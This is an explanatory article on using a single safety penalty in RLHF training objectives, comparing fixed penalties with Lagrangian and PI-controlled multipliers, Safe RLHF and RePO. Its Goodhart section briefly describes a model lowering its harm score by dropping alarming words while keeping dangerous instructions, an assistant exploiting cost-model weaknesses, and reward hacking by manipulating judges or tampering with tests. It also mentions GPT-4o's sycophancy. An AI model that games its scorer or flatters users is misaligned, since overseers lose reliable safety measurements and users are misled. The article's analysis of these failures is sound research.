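# Goodhart failure when a single safety penalty is the only safeguard in a training objective

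## What a single safety penalty in a training objective is

A training objective is a formula whose value training tries to maximize. A safety penalty is a term in that formula that lowers the value when the model's outputs look harmful. Developers use it to represent a safety requirement, which is a property they want the trained model to have. The method is popular partly because it is easy. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that adding a weighted term leaves a single objective, which standard training code can handle with close to the usual computation per step. The difficulties described below concern training runs in which this penalty is the only safeguard.

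### The objective and its symbols

Take a chat assistant that its developer wants to be helpful without doing harm. A common way to train it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant writes replies to a stream of prompts, a scorer rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that highly rated replies become more likely. With one safety penalty, the quantity to maximise is

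J = E[R] − λE[C] − β·KL

where E[·] stands for the average over prompts and over the replies that the assistant gives to them.

R is the reward, here a score for helpfulness. It usually comes from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a reply. Annotators choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score that reply higher. Most developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b is σ(R(a) − R(b)). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

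A second learned model, the cost model, produces the harm score C, where higher is worse. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark each reply as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, and then to rank pairs of replies for harmlessness separately from helpfulness. Their cost model learned from both the safety labels and the harmlessness rankings, so its score ranks replies by harm and also classifies them as harmful if they score above zero or harmless if below.

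The penalty coefficient λ sets how many points of reward one point of measured harm cancels. Suppose a change in the assistant's behaviour gains 3 points of reward and adds 1 point of measured harm. At λ = 2 the change raises J by 1, so training favours it. At λ = 4 it lowers J by 1, so training works against it. Dai and colleagues used this combination of scores, with λ fixed throughout training, as a baseline for their own method and tried seven coefficients between 0.01 and 100. That wide range reflects a difficulty that Ramirez and colleagues describe. The coefficient relates quantities in different units, so a developer has no straightforward way to choose a starting value.

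KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's output distribution has moved from that of the original model. It is the average, over replies the trained assistant writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the assistant gave the reply and the probability the original model would have given it. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes movement away from the original model. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include such a term. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) explains that the term is meant to keep the model near the region where the reward model had good training data.

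The KL term limits how far a model moves from its starting point, but it doesn't measure whether the model is safe. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its replies on the evaluation set to be harmful. A model identical to Alpaca-7B would have a divergence of zero and the same rate of harmful replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also note that tiny but well-aimed changes could alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

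### When the penalty stands alone

Only the λE[C] term in J responds to harm. The formula sets no constraint level, meaning a limit on how much measured harm the assistant may cause. By contrast, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the Safe RLHF problem as maximising reward minus the KL term, subject to the average cost staying at or below a threshold. Without a threshold, the level of measured harm that training reaches is whatever results from the choice of λ. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this affects accountability, because a developer can relax the requirement by lowering λ and the change can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible decision that others can contest.

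An objective with a single safety penalty also has no second safety measure to check the penalty's errors. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such an error in the Safe RLHF cost model. A user asks for sensitive information from government databases, and the reply refuses, warning that social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets) is dangerous and unethical. The cost model scored this refusal at 0.70, which counts as unsafe. The paper attributes such errors to trigger words like "dangerous" and "unethical". An assistant trained under this penalty would lose points for a plain warning, and no other term in J would make up the loss.

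Finally, no one checks the trained assistant against anything outside the objective. An example from OpenAI shows the kind of flaw this can miss. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recounts that OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and rolled it back on 28 April because the model had begun to validate nearly anything a user told it. The training run had looked healthy on the company's own metrics, but they did not reveal this sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Lambert adds that expert testers had reported that the model "felt off", but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy.

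### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the general reason to distrust a score that is being optimised. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular wording, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in 1997, is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

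A proxy is a measured quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want. In the chat assistant's objective, R is a proxy for helpfulness and C is a proxy for harm. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when the proxy is optimised, and distinguishes four mechanisms that cause it.

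Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for extreme values of the proxy also selects for extreme error. With a harm score, the lowest-scoring replies would be somewhat more harmful as a group than their scores suggest, because they would include many whose harm the cost model happened to underestimate. For the simplest case, in which goal and noise are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues calculate that the expected true gain is the measured gain multiplied by Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of the measured improvement is real. The true quantity still improves in this case, but more slowly than the score, so this kind of noise cannot by itself make an assistant more harmful while its harm score falls.

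In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracked the goal only across the range of cases that people had observed, and optimisation pushes the system out of that range. The harm score would keep falling on replies unlike any the annotators labelled, while actual harm levelled off or rose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. It describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

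Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which does not teach them anything. Similarly, a model could lower its harm score by removing alarming words from a reply while keeping the dangerous instructions. This is possible with the Safe RLHF cost model, which Pandit and colleagues say can miss harmful replies that avoid the flagged words.

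Adversarial Goodhart needs an agent with goals of its own. The standard illustration, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A harm score would fail this way if the assistant exploited weaknesses in the cost model to make its replies look safe. In 2022 Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, already lists manipulation of the scoring judge and tampering with tests among the forms of reward hacking, the practice of raising the measured reward while failing the intended task.

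*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to an earlier version of the classification, objects that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful and that Goodhart's original law does not seem to be about the regressional variant. The second objection has some merit, because when the only error is noise, the score overstates progress but still tracks it. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that the variants often occur together. A developer using a harm score most needs to know whether actual harm is still falling, even if more slowly than the score, or has begun to rise.

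### Optimisation pressure

According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the size of a Goodhart effect depends on how strongly training or search optimises the proxy. This is called optimisation pressure, and researchers usually measure it by the number of training steps, the number of candidates searched, or KL divergence.

Training steps are the updates that the algorithm has made to the model. Counting candidates suits a different method, best-of-n, which involves no training. For each prompt, the developer draws n replies, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. With the chat assistant, the developer could draw 16 replies, compute R − λC for each and show the user the winner. The model's weights don't change, but users see a different distribution of replies, whose distance from the original is KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Even a very large search moves the distribution only a moderate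 distance. KL is about 1.8 nats (the unit when one uses natural logarithms) for n = 16, about 5.9 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest search that Gao and colleagues ran.

In the same experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a comparable improvement. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL works well for comparing runs of the same method but poorly across methods. A reinforcement learning run at 10 nats may have put less pressure on its proxy than a best-of-n search at 6. When the researchers plotted results against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike.

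Enough optimisation pressure can lead to overoptimisation, where the proxy keeps improving while the intended outcome gets worse. Observing this requires a gold score, a stronger measure that experimenters treat as the truth and keep out of the optimisation. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold score and found that this score first rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. A developer with a real harm score has no gold score. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that one cannot locate the breaking point in advance. That claim is probably too strong for a laboratory set-up like Gao and colleagues', where curves fitted at low pressure predicted results at higher pressure, but those predictions depended on having the gold score.

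### Two gaps between the penalty and the requirement

The chat assistant's objective can miss the safety requirement in two unrelated ways. One is the gap between a penalty and a limit, and it would exist even if C measured harm perfectly. Compare J with the constrained version of the same problem:

maximise E[R] − β·KL, subject to E[C] ≤ d

where d is the constraint level. In the constrained version, no amount of helpfulness makes up for an average harm score above d. In J, helpfulness can always make up for harm, at the rate λ. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses and ends up producing a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, a trade that the objective never states. They do not object to penalties in general, and accept them for soft preferences, where trading one good against another is what the developer intends. Their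 complaint is about requirements that are not up for trade. For some problems, they prove, no fixed coefficient leads to the solution that the limit would select.

The other gap is between the harm score and actual harm. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the true objective and its stand-in the "proxy gap", and a harm score has one before optimisation begins. The agreement rate on safety among Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers was 66.53%. Their cost model, trained on data from all rounds of their work, matched the annotators' safe or unsafe label on 85.83% of test cases, so it disagreed with them on about one in seven.

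Some of the error comes from the way the cost model learns. When annotators rank k replies to a prompt, they produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels of safe or unsafe, so ten replies yield 45 comparisons and 10 labels. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, so that the model scores a harmless reply as unsafe only because annotators ranked other replies as more harmless. They construct a case with five replies in which this happens. They train their own cost model on the labels alone, and by their measurement it agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. They labelled as unsafe any reply with information that could assist wrongdoing, whatever the user's purpose, which may not suit a developer who wants an assistant to answer a novelist's question about locks.

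Closing one of these gaps does not close the other. If the score is faulty, actual harm can rise even while the assistant stays within a strict limit on it. Even with a perfect score, a fixed penalty lets training accept some harmful replies in exchange for reward. The method of Pandit and colleagues addresses the score with the new cost model and the fixed penalty with a modified one, λ·max(E[C] − d, 0), which brings a stated threshold back into the objective by penalizing only harm above d.

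## Why a fixed penalty does not enforce a limit

Even with a perfect harm score, training with a fixed penalty coefficient can leave the chat assistant above the permitted level of harm, or so far below it that the assistant is needlessly less helpful. Both failures follow from the mathematics of constrained optimisation.

### The constrained problem and the weighted sum

Work on optimisation usually minimises, so the signs in J change. Let x stand for everything training can adjust, f(x) for the quantity it should make small, g(x) for measured harm and ε for the constraint level. For the chat assistant, f is −(E[R] − β·KL), g is E[C] and ε is the limit d. The constrained problem is

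minimise f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ ε

and training with a fixed penalty replaces it with

minimise f(x) + c·g(x)

where c is the fixed coefficient. (From here on, λ stands for a coefficient that changes during training.) The limit ε does not appear in the weighted sum, so any connection between the two problems has to come through the choice of c.

Ramirez and colleagues prove that such a connection exists when f and g are convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below the graph. The right coefficient is then λ*, the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, which is the rate at which f would fall if the developer loosened the limit slightly. Take f(x) = (x − 2)² with the limit x ≤ 1. The best permitted value is x = 1, where f falls at a rate of 2 as x increases, so λ* = 2. The weighted sum (x − 2)² + 2x is lowest at x = 1. With c =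 1 it is lowest at x = 1.5, which breaks the limit, and with c = 3 it is lowest at x = 0.5, which makes f higher than the limit requires.

Even the right coefficient may not enforce the limit, because several solutions can tie. With f(x) = −x and g(x) = x, a coefficient of 1 makes the weighted sum zero for every x, so every level of harm minimises it equally well. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that several policies can also maximise the same weighted sum in reinforcement learning.

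### A problem that no coefficient solves

Without convexity, there may be no right coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues show this with the problem of minimising f(x) = cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to g(x) = sin x ≤ ε. Over this range cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit permits. When ε = 0.5, this is x = π/6, where g is exactly 0.5 and f is about 0.866.

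Now minimise cos x + c·sin x instead. The second derivative, −cos x − c·sin x, is negative for every c ≥ 0, so the curve is shaped like a hill and its lowest point must be at one end of the range. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, which leaves these cases:

- If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2. Measured harm is 1, twice the limit.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0. Measured harm is zero, but f is 1 instead of 0.866.
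- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

No coefficient puts the minimum of the weighted sum at π/6. Even the Lagrange multiplier (ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.577 here) does not work, because with that coefficient the weighted sum reaches its maximum at π/6, making it the worst point in the range.

A graph with f on one axis and g on the other shows why. As x goes from 0 to π/2, the pair (cos x, sin x) traces a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). This is the trade-off curve, the set of best available combinations of f and g. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the coefficient. Minimising the sum means sliding that line towards the origin as far as it can go while still touching the curve. Because the quarter circle bulges away from the origin, the last contact is always at one of its ends. If the curve sagged towards the origin, the line could touch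 it anywhere along its length, and changing the slope would move the point of contact smoothly. In general, a weighted sum reaches only those points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the outline of a string pulled tight around the side facing the origin. To check whether the envelope includes the point at the limit, a developer would need to know the curve around that point, which means solving the constrained problem first.

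For a language model, E[R] and E[C] are averages, so they change linearly with the probabilities that the assistant gives to its replies, and KL divergence is a convex function of those probabilities. If training could set every probability freely, the problem would be convex and some coefficient would lead to the limit. But training adjusts the network's weights, and the probabilities depend on the weights in a complicated, non-convex way, so the guarantee no longer applies. The cosine example proves that a fixed coefficient can fail at every value, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a large model. Finding a good coefficient is difficult with or without convexity.

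### Finding the coefficient by trial and error

Ramirez and colleagues measured this problem on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They required the network to be sparse, with at most 50% of its weights active. They penalised the share of active weights and searched for the penalty coefficient by bisection. The search started with a very low and a very high coefficient, then repeatedly tried the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the two coefficients whose results fell on either side of the 50% target. Each trial required a full training run.

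| Run | Coefficient | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search stopped at the seventh run because the result was within one percentage point of the target, though it still exceeded the limit. The paper adds that an unnecessarily high coefficient reduces performance, but its results barely show this, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs. The experiment does show that searching for a coefficient requires repeated training runs, which take little compute for a digit classifier but a lot for a large language model.

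The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning. In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023), no penalty coefficient suited all five simulated control tasks. Coefficients of 0.1 or less often brought higher reward but broke the limit, while coefficients of 1, 10 and 100 usually reduced both the violation and the reward.

A coefficient that works can also stop working when the scale of the reward changes. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy under a limit unchanged but makes the correct multiplier ten times larger. If the chat assistant's reward model were retrained and its scores spread twice as widely, the unchanged safety penalty would have half its former effect relative to the reward. In the blog post *Why are machine learning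 algorithms hard to tune?*, Korshunova blames much of the tuning difficulty in machine learning on such weighted sums, which she describes as the standard approach.

### Accountability

Ramirez and colleagues base their accountability argument on a constraint level being a true-or-false claim about the model. If a developer states that average harm will not exceed 0.1, anyone with access to the measurements can check. To illustrate what can happen without such a claim, they describe a classifier that must treat two groups equally, with a fairness gap of zero. Its developer lowers the penalty coefficient, accepts a small gap in return for accuracy, and reports only the accuracy.

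A reviewer can interpret a change in a constraint's limit, ε, more easily than a change in a penalty coefficient. Because ε is in the units of the harm score, a reviewer who sees it go from 0.1 to 0.2 knows that the developer has relaxed the requirement and by how much. The reviewer can't learn this from seeing a coefficient go from 4 to 3, because the effect of that change depends on the scale of the reward and the shape of the trade-off curve. Using a constraint does not guarantee honesty, since a developer can raise ε between runs and tell no one. A developer who trains with a fixed penalty can still publish a limit and test the finished model against it.

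### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the coefficient during training. It uses the function

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ·(g(x) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

and looks for the x that makes L smallest when λ takes whatever value makes L largest. If g(x) is above ε, the bracket is positive and L grows without bound as λ grows, so no such x can be the answer. If g(x) is below ε, the largest value of L is at λ = 0, where only f(x) remains. The search therefore comes down to finding the smallest f among the models that respect the limit, which is the constrained problem.

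In practice, training alternates between the model and the multiplier:

1. Measure the current model's harm and subtract the limit, which gives the violation e = g(x) − ε.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η·e), where η is a step size.
3. Take an ordinary training step on f(x) + λ·g(x), using the new λ.
4. Return to step 1.

Suppose the limit on the assistant's average harm is 0.10 and the current average is 0.30. With η = 0.5, the multiplier λ rises by 0.10, and the next training step gives more weight to reducing harm. If the average later falls to 0.06, λ drops by 0.02 and the reward regains some influence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". Developers usually start λ at zero. If they set η to zero, λ stays at its starting value and the penalty is fixed. Dai and colleagues applied such a multiplier to a language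 model in Safe RLHF.

The developer must also choose the step size η, but in an experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, more step sizes worked than fixed coefficients. They trained a classifier for 400 data points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as fixed coefficients and then as step sizes for the multiplier λ. None of the fixed coefficients came within a percentage point of the target. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next value tested, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. The Lagrangian method ended at the target for 15 of the 20 step sizes, with an accuracy of about 84%. With the five smallest, λ grew too slowly or not at all, so training ended before the classifier reached the target.

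The comparison slightly favours the multiplier because the grid of fixed coefficients was coarse. In the successful runs λ settled at around 1.83 to 1.86, between two neighbouring coefficients on the grid, and the paper acknowledges that a finer search might have found a fixed value that worked. Even so, the multiplier method is more tolerant of a bad setting, because a badly chosen step size makes training slow or unstable without changing the problem being solved, whereas a badly chosen coefficient defines a different problem. The multiplier added about 5% to the computation per run in this experiment and under 2% in a sparsity experiment. A multiplier that never stops growing is also a useful warning sign, since it often means that training cannot reach any model that satisfies the limit.

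### Oscillation and the PI controller

The multiplier reacts late because each update adds the latest violation to the old value, so λ is in effect a running total of past violations. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, explain how this produces oscillation. λ keeps rising while harm is above the limit, even if harm is already falling fast. By the time harm reaches the limit, λ is so high that it pushes harm well below it. λ then declines while harm stays below the limit, often until it is too small to keep harm down, and harm rises above the limit again.

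Stooke and colleagues recognised that the standard multiplier update is a form of integral control, which is what control engineers call a rule that responds only to accumulated error. They tested it in Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the environments. A larger step size reduced the oscillation, but the robots earned less reward, apparently because λ swung between extremes and interrupted their learning.

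Their remedy borrows another part of control theory. A proportional–integral (PI) controller also takes account of how the violation has changed since the previous step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·eₜ + κ·(eₜ − eₜ₋₁))

Here eₜ is the current violation, eₜ₋₁ is the previous one, and κ is the strength of the correction. Suppose η = 0.5 and κ = 1. If the violation has just fallen from 0.30 to 0.10, the plain rule raises λ by 0.05. The PI rule changes λ by 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, lowering it even though harm is still above the limit. If the violation has grown from 0.10 to 0.30, the plain rule raises λ by 0.15 and the PI rule raises it by 0.35. The correction slows the approach to the limit and speeds up the response when the violation grows.

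Sohrabi and colleagues compared the rules on an image classifier in which no layer could keep more than 30% of its weights. Under the plain rule, the layers ended about 5 to 28 percentage points below their limits, and test accuracy was 84.1%. Under their version of the PI rule, the layers ended between 1.7 points below and 0.1 points above their limits, and test accuracy was 86.2%. A separate test with one limit for the whole network showed that κ can be set too high. Raising it steadily reduced the overshoot, but eventually the network kept more weights than the limit allowed.

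The PI rule also solves the cosine problem. With plain updates, Ramirez and colleagues found that x either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at one end of the range. With a PI controller, both x and λ reached their correct values at each limit they reported, from 0.1 to 0.8. The controller changes only the multiplier's updates, yet it lets x settle at π/6, which is the top of a hill when λ is 0.577. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain why in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. They prove that PI updates are equivalent to an older technique, the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a quadratic penalty on violations to L. In the cosine problem, this penalty would be (w/2)·(sin x − 0.5)², where w is its weight. It changes the curvature at π/6 from about −1.15 to −1.15 + 0.75w, so for w above roughly 1.54, π/6 becomes the bottom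 of a valley, where gradient descent can settle.

The proof assumes one simple gradient step on the model for each update of the multiplier, and it guarantees convergence only from a starting point near a solution. Experimental results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) compared plain updates with PID control, which adds a third, derivative term that responds to rising harm, and found no significant difference in performance even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the strength of the derivative term on a simulated car task and recorded violation rates from 50.55% to 99.80%. That paper promotes a rival controller, but *LOCU* (2026), which dealt with several constraints at once, also found that only a narrow range of settings tracked the limits stably. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in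 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

Noisy measurements make tuning harder. In a fairness experiment, Sohrabi and colleagues found that the proportional term amplified random errors in the measured violation, so they had to smooth the measurements with a moving average. A developer training a chat assistant would face similar noise, because each estimate of average harm comes from a limited batch of sampled replies. The Lagrangian method therefore still requires tuning, but it has the advantage that the developer can detect when the tuning has failed by comparing measured harm with ε.

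### When a fixed penalty may be good enough

In response to one objection, Ramirez and colleagues concede that their exception for soft preferences also covers proxy quantities without a clear threshold. A hard limit on such a quantity would draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem warrants. This matters for harm scores because a developer may be certain that the assistant must not help anyone build a weapon and still not know which average value of C corresponds to that requirement.

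There are also practical reasons to use a fixed penalty. It is convenient and often gives an acceptable result after moderate tuning, while constrained training can oscillate or diverge. The paper replies that the Lagrangian method reuses most of the same training code, and that reaching an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. This reply is persuasive when the requirement is non-negotiable. It is weaker when a developer has found a coefficient that keeps measured harm under a known limit and checks this after every run, because the model then meets the limit whichever method produced it.

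Another objection is that a model can stay within a limit on its training data and exceed it on new cases. The paper accepts this but notes that penalties have the same weakness. For the chat assistant, the multiplier may settle at a value that keeps the model within the limit on the training prompts, but users will send different ones.

### Penalising only the violation

The paper's criticism does not extend to every fixed coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise violations of the limit rather than g itself. A simple version is

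minimise f(x) + c·max(0, g(x) − ε)

The penalty is zero while harm stays below the limit and grows in proportion to any excess above it. Once harm is below the limit, reducing it further does not improve the objective. Pandit and colleagues use a rectified penalty of this form for language models.

In the earlier convex example, (x − 2)² with the limit x ≤ 1, the objective slopes downward at a rate of 2 at x = 1, and the penalty adds c to the slope above that point. Any c of at least 2, whether 3 or 100, therefore puts the minimum exactly at x = 1. Under the weighted sum, c = 3 pushed x down to 0.5. The developer now only needs a large enough c instead of a single correct value.

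A penalty with this property is called an exact penalty because it gives the constrained solution at a finite coefficient. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a theorem for reinforcement learning that the penalised and constrained problems share their optimal solutions if the coefficient is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. The sharp corner at the limit is essential. With a squared penalty, c·max(0, x − 1)², the minimum in the same example is at x = 1 + 1/(1 + c), which is 1.1 for c = 9 and 1.01 for c = 99 but never reaches 1 at any finite c. A squared penalty is almost flat near the limit, so a small violation adds almost nothing to the objective. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and only certain penalties with corners are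 exact at a finite value, under further conditions.

The rule about the largest multiplier depends on those conditions. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), which uses the same penalty, assumes that an optimal policy and multiplier exist for the version of the problem in which the multiplier is chosen first. The cosine problem has no multiplier for which π/6 minimises the Lagrangian, so the rule fails there. With a penalty of c·max(0, sin x − 0.5), the objective is about 0.866 at π/6 and c/2 at π/2. The correct answer, π/6, is the overall minimum only if c exceeds √3 (about 1.73), which is three times the multiplier of 0.577. Even then, gradient descent can miss it. At c = 2, a run that starts at x = 1.2 moves away from the limit and ends at π/2, where harm is twice the permitted level.

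A cautious developer might respond by making c very large. *CSPO* warns that in deep reinforcement learning, large coefficients can amplify gradient noise and make the trained policy overly conservative. Noise also affects the penalty directly. Suppose the assistant's true average harm is slightly below the limit, but estimates from small batches scatter on both sides of it. Estimates above the limit incur a penalty with no offsetting credit for those below it, so training keeps pushing harm down after the assistant has met the requirement.

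## What a limit on average harm lets through

The constrained methods described so far limit E[C], the average harm score. Dai and colleagues applied this kind of limit to language-model training in October 2023 with Safe RLHF, which they believe was the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. An assistant trained this way can stay within the limit even if many of its replies are unsafe, because very low scores on some replies offset high scores on others.

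### Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm because the two often conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so an annotator who must pick a single better reply has to decide which quality matters more. When Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for one overall preference, they agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, less often than when they judged helpfulness (69.00%) or safety separately. A model trained on the overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than the Safe RLHF model's.

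The researchers first wrote the safety requirement as C ≤ 0 for every possible reply to any prompt. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they replaced it with a limit on the average, E[C] ≤ d. They trained in three rounds, with d at 0 in the first and −3 in the other two.

To enforce the limit, the algorithm keeps a moving average of the cost model's scores, which smooths out differences between batches, and updates the Lagrange multiplier λ by the rule

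ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − d)

where α is a step size. Suppose λ = 1, α = 0.04 and d = −3. If the moving average is −1, the violation is 2, so ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes about 1.08. If the average then falls to −4, there is slack and λ drops to about 1.04. Because the rule changes the logarithm, λ shrinks when harm is low but never reaches zero.

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with fixed coefficients of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each trained model's replies against those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model. The two lowest and three highest coefficients improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Coefficients of 1 and 2 avoided these extremes but produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. They tested no values between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a fixed coefficient in one of those gaps might have done better.

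The paper's best-known result is a fall in harmful replies from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to crowdworkers' labels. This compares the model after three rounds with Alpaca-7B, not with a model trained under a fixed coefficient. Each round also added new preference data, and from the second round the prompts included some that researchers wrote to provoke harmful replies. The multiplier may have contributed to the improvement, but the figure does not show how much.

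### How safe replies offset unsafe ones

If 90 of 100 replies have a cost of −1 and the other 10 have a cost of +8, the average is (−90 + 80)/100 = −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of the replies are unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect safety compensation. In their example, the reply to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the reply to another has a cost of +5, so the average is −2.5 even though one of the two users receives an unsafe reply.

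The scale of the cost model makes the problem worse. In Safe RLHF, σ(C) is the modelled probability that a reply with cost C is more harmful than one on the border between safe and unsafe. This probability is about 0.7% at C = −5 and less than 0.01% at C = −10. Both replies are almost certainly harmless, but the second lowers the total cost by five more points, enough to offset a reply at +5 that is almost certainly harmful. An assistant can therefore offset a dangerous answer in the average by phrasing a harmless one even more cautiously.

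Lowering the limit doesn't itself restrict how many replies are unsafe. With a limit of −3, a batch with 26 replies at −12 and 74 unsafe replies at +0.1 still passes, because its average is about −3.05. This is an extreme case, and in practice a lower average usually comes with fewer unsafe replies.

Training can be expected to push average harm right up to the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which uses the same kind of limit, proves that whenever the optimal multiplier is above zero, the optimal policy's average harm exactly equals the limit. A safer policy would give up reward, and the objective gives no credit for the extra safety. The paper describes its safety guarantee as a "soft-constraint interpretation inherited from Safe RLHF".

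The same analysis shows what happens to individual replies. If training could set every probability freely, the best policy for a given λ would multiply the original model's probability for each reply by a factor proportional to

exp((R − λC)/β)

With λ = 1 and β = 1, a refusal with reward 0 and cost −1 has R − λC = 1, while a detailed harmful answer with reward 10 and cost +8 has R − λC = 2. Training would make the harmful answer about 2.7 times more likely relative to the refusal than it was in the original model. Training adjusts λ until average harm meets the limit, but at that value of λ, a harmful reply with a high enough reward still scores higher than a refusal.

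### Counting only positive costs

Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so safe replies count as zero however low their original scores. In the batch of 100, the 10 unsafe replies contribute 80 points and the rest contribute none, so the rectified average is 0.8 and the batch fails a limit of zero. Since no rectified cost can be negative, the average can be zero only if every reply has a cost of zero or less. A limit of zero on the rectified average is therefore equivalent to the rule for individual replies that Dai and colleagues had set aside.

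For replies that the cost model scores as safe, RePO trains only for greater helpfulness, so it gives no credit for extra caution. For unsafe replies, it combines reward and cost, with λ as the weight on cost. After each batch, it raises λ by α times the rectified average. With α = 0.1, the batch of 100 would raise λ by 0.08, whereas a plain additive update using the ordinary average would lower it by 0.01.

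The weight λ never falls, because a rectified average is never negative. To keep it from growing too large, Peng and colleagues capped it at 15 when they trained Alpaca-7B. The proof of equivalence lets λ grow without bound, but a capped λ makes the penalty for harm finite, so a harmful reply with a high enough reward can still outweigh its penalty.

Peng and colleagues tested this on three sets of training prompts, on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above, near or below zero. They trained with Safe RLHF and with RePO on each set, repeating every run with five random seeds, and counted the unsafe replies in each batch of 128. Near the end of training, about a third of the replies in each Safe RLHF batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under RePO. On the third set, nearly half the replies were unsafe at the start, but the average cost was already below the limit. Safe RLHF therefore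 put little pressure on the model to become safer, and its safety did not improve.

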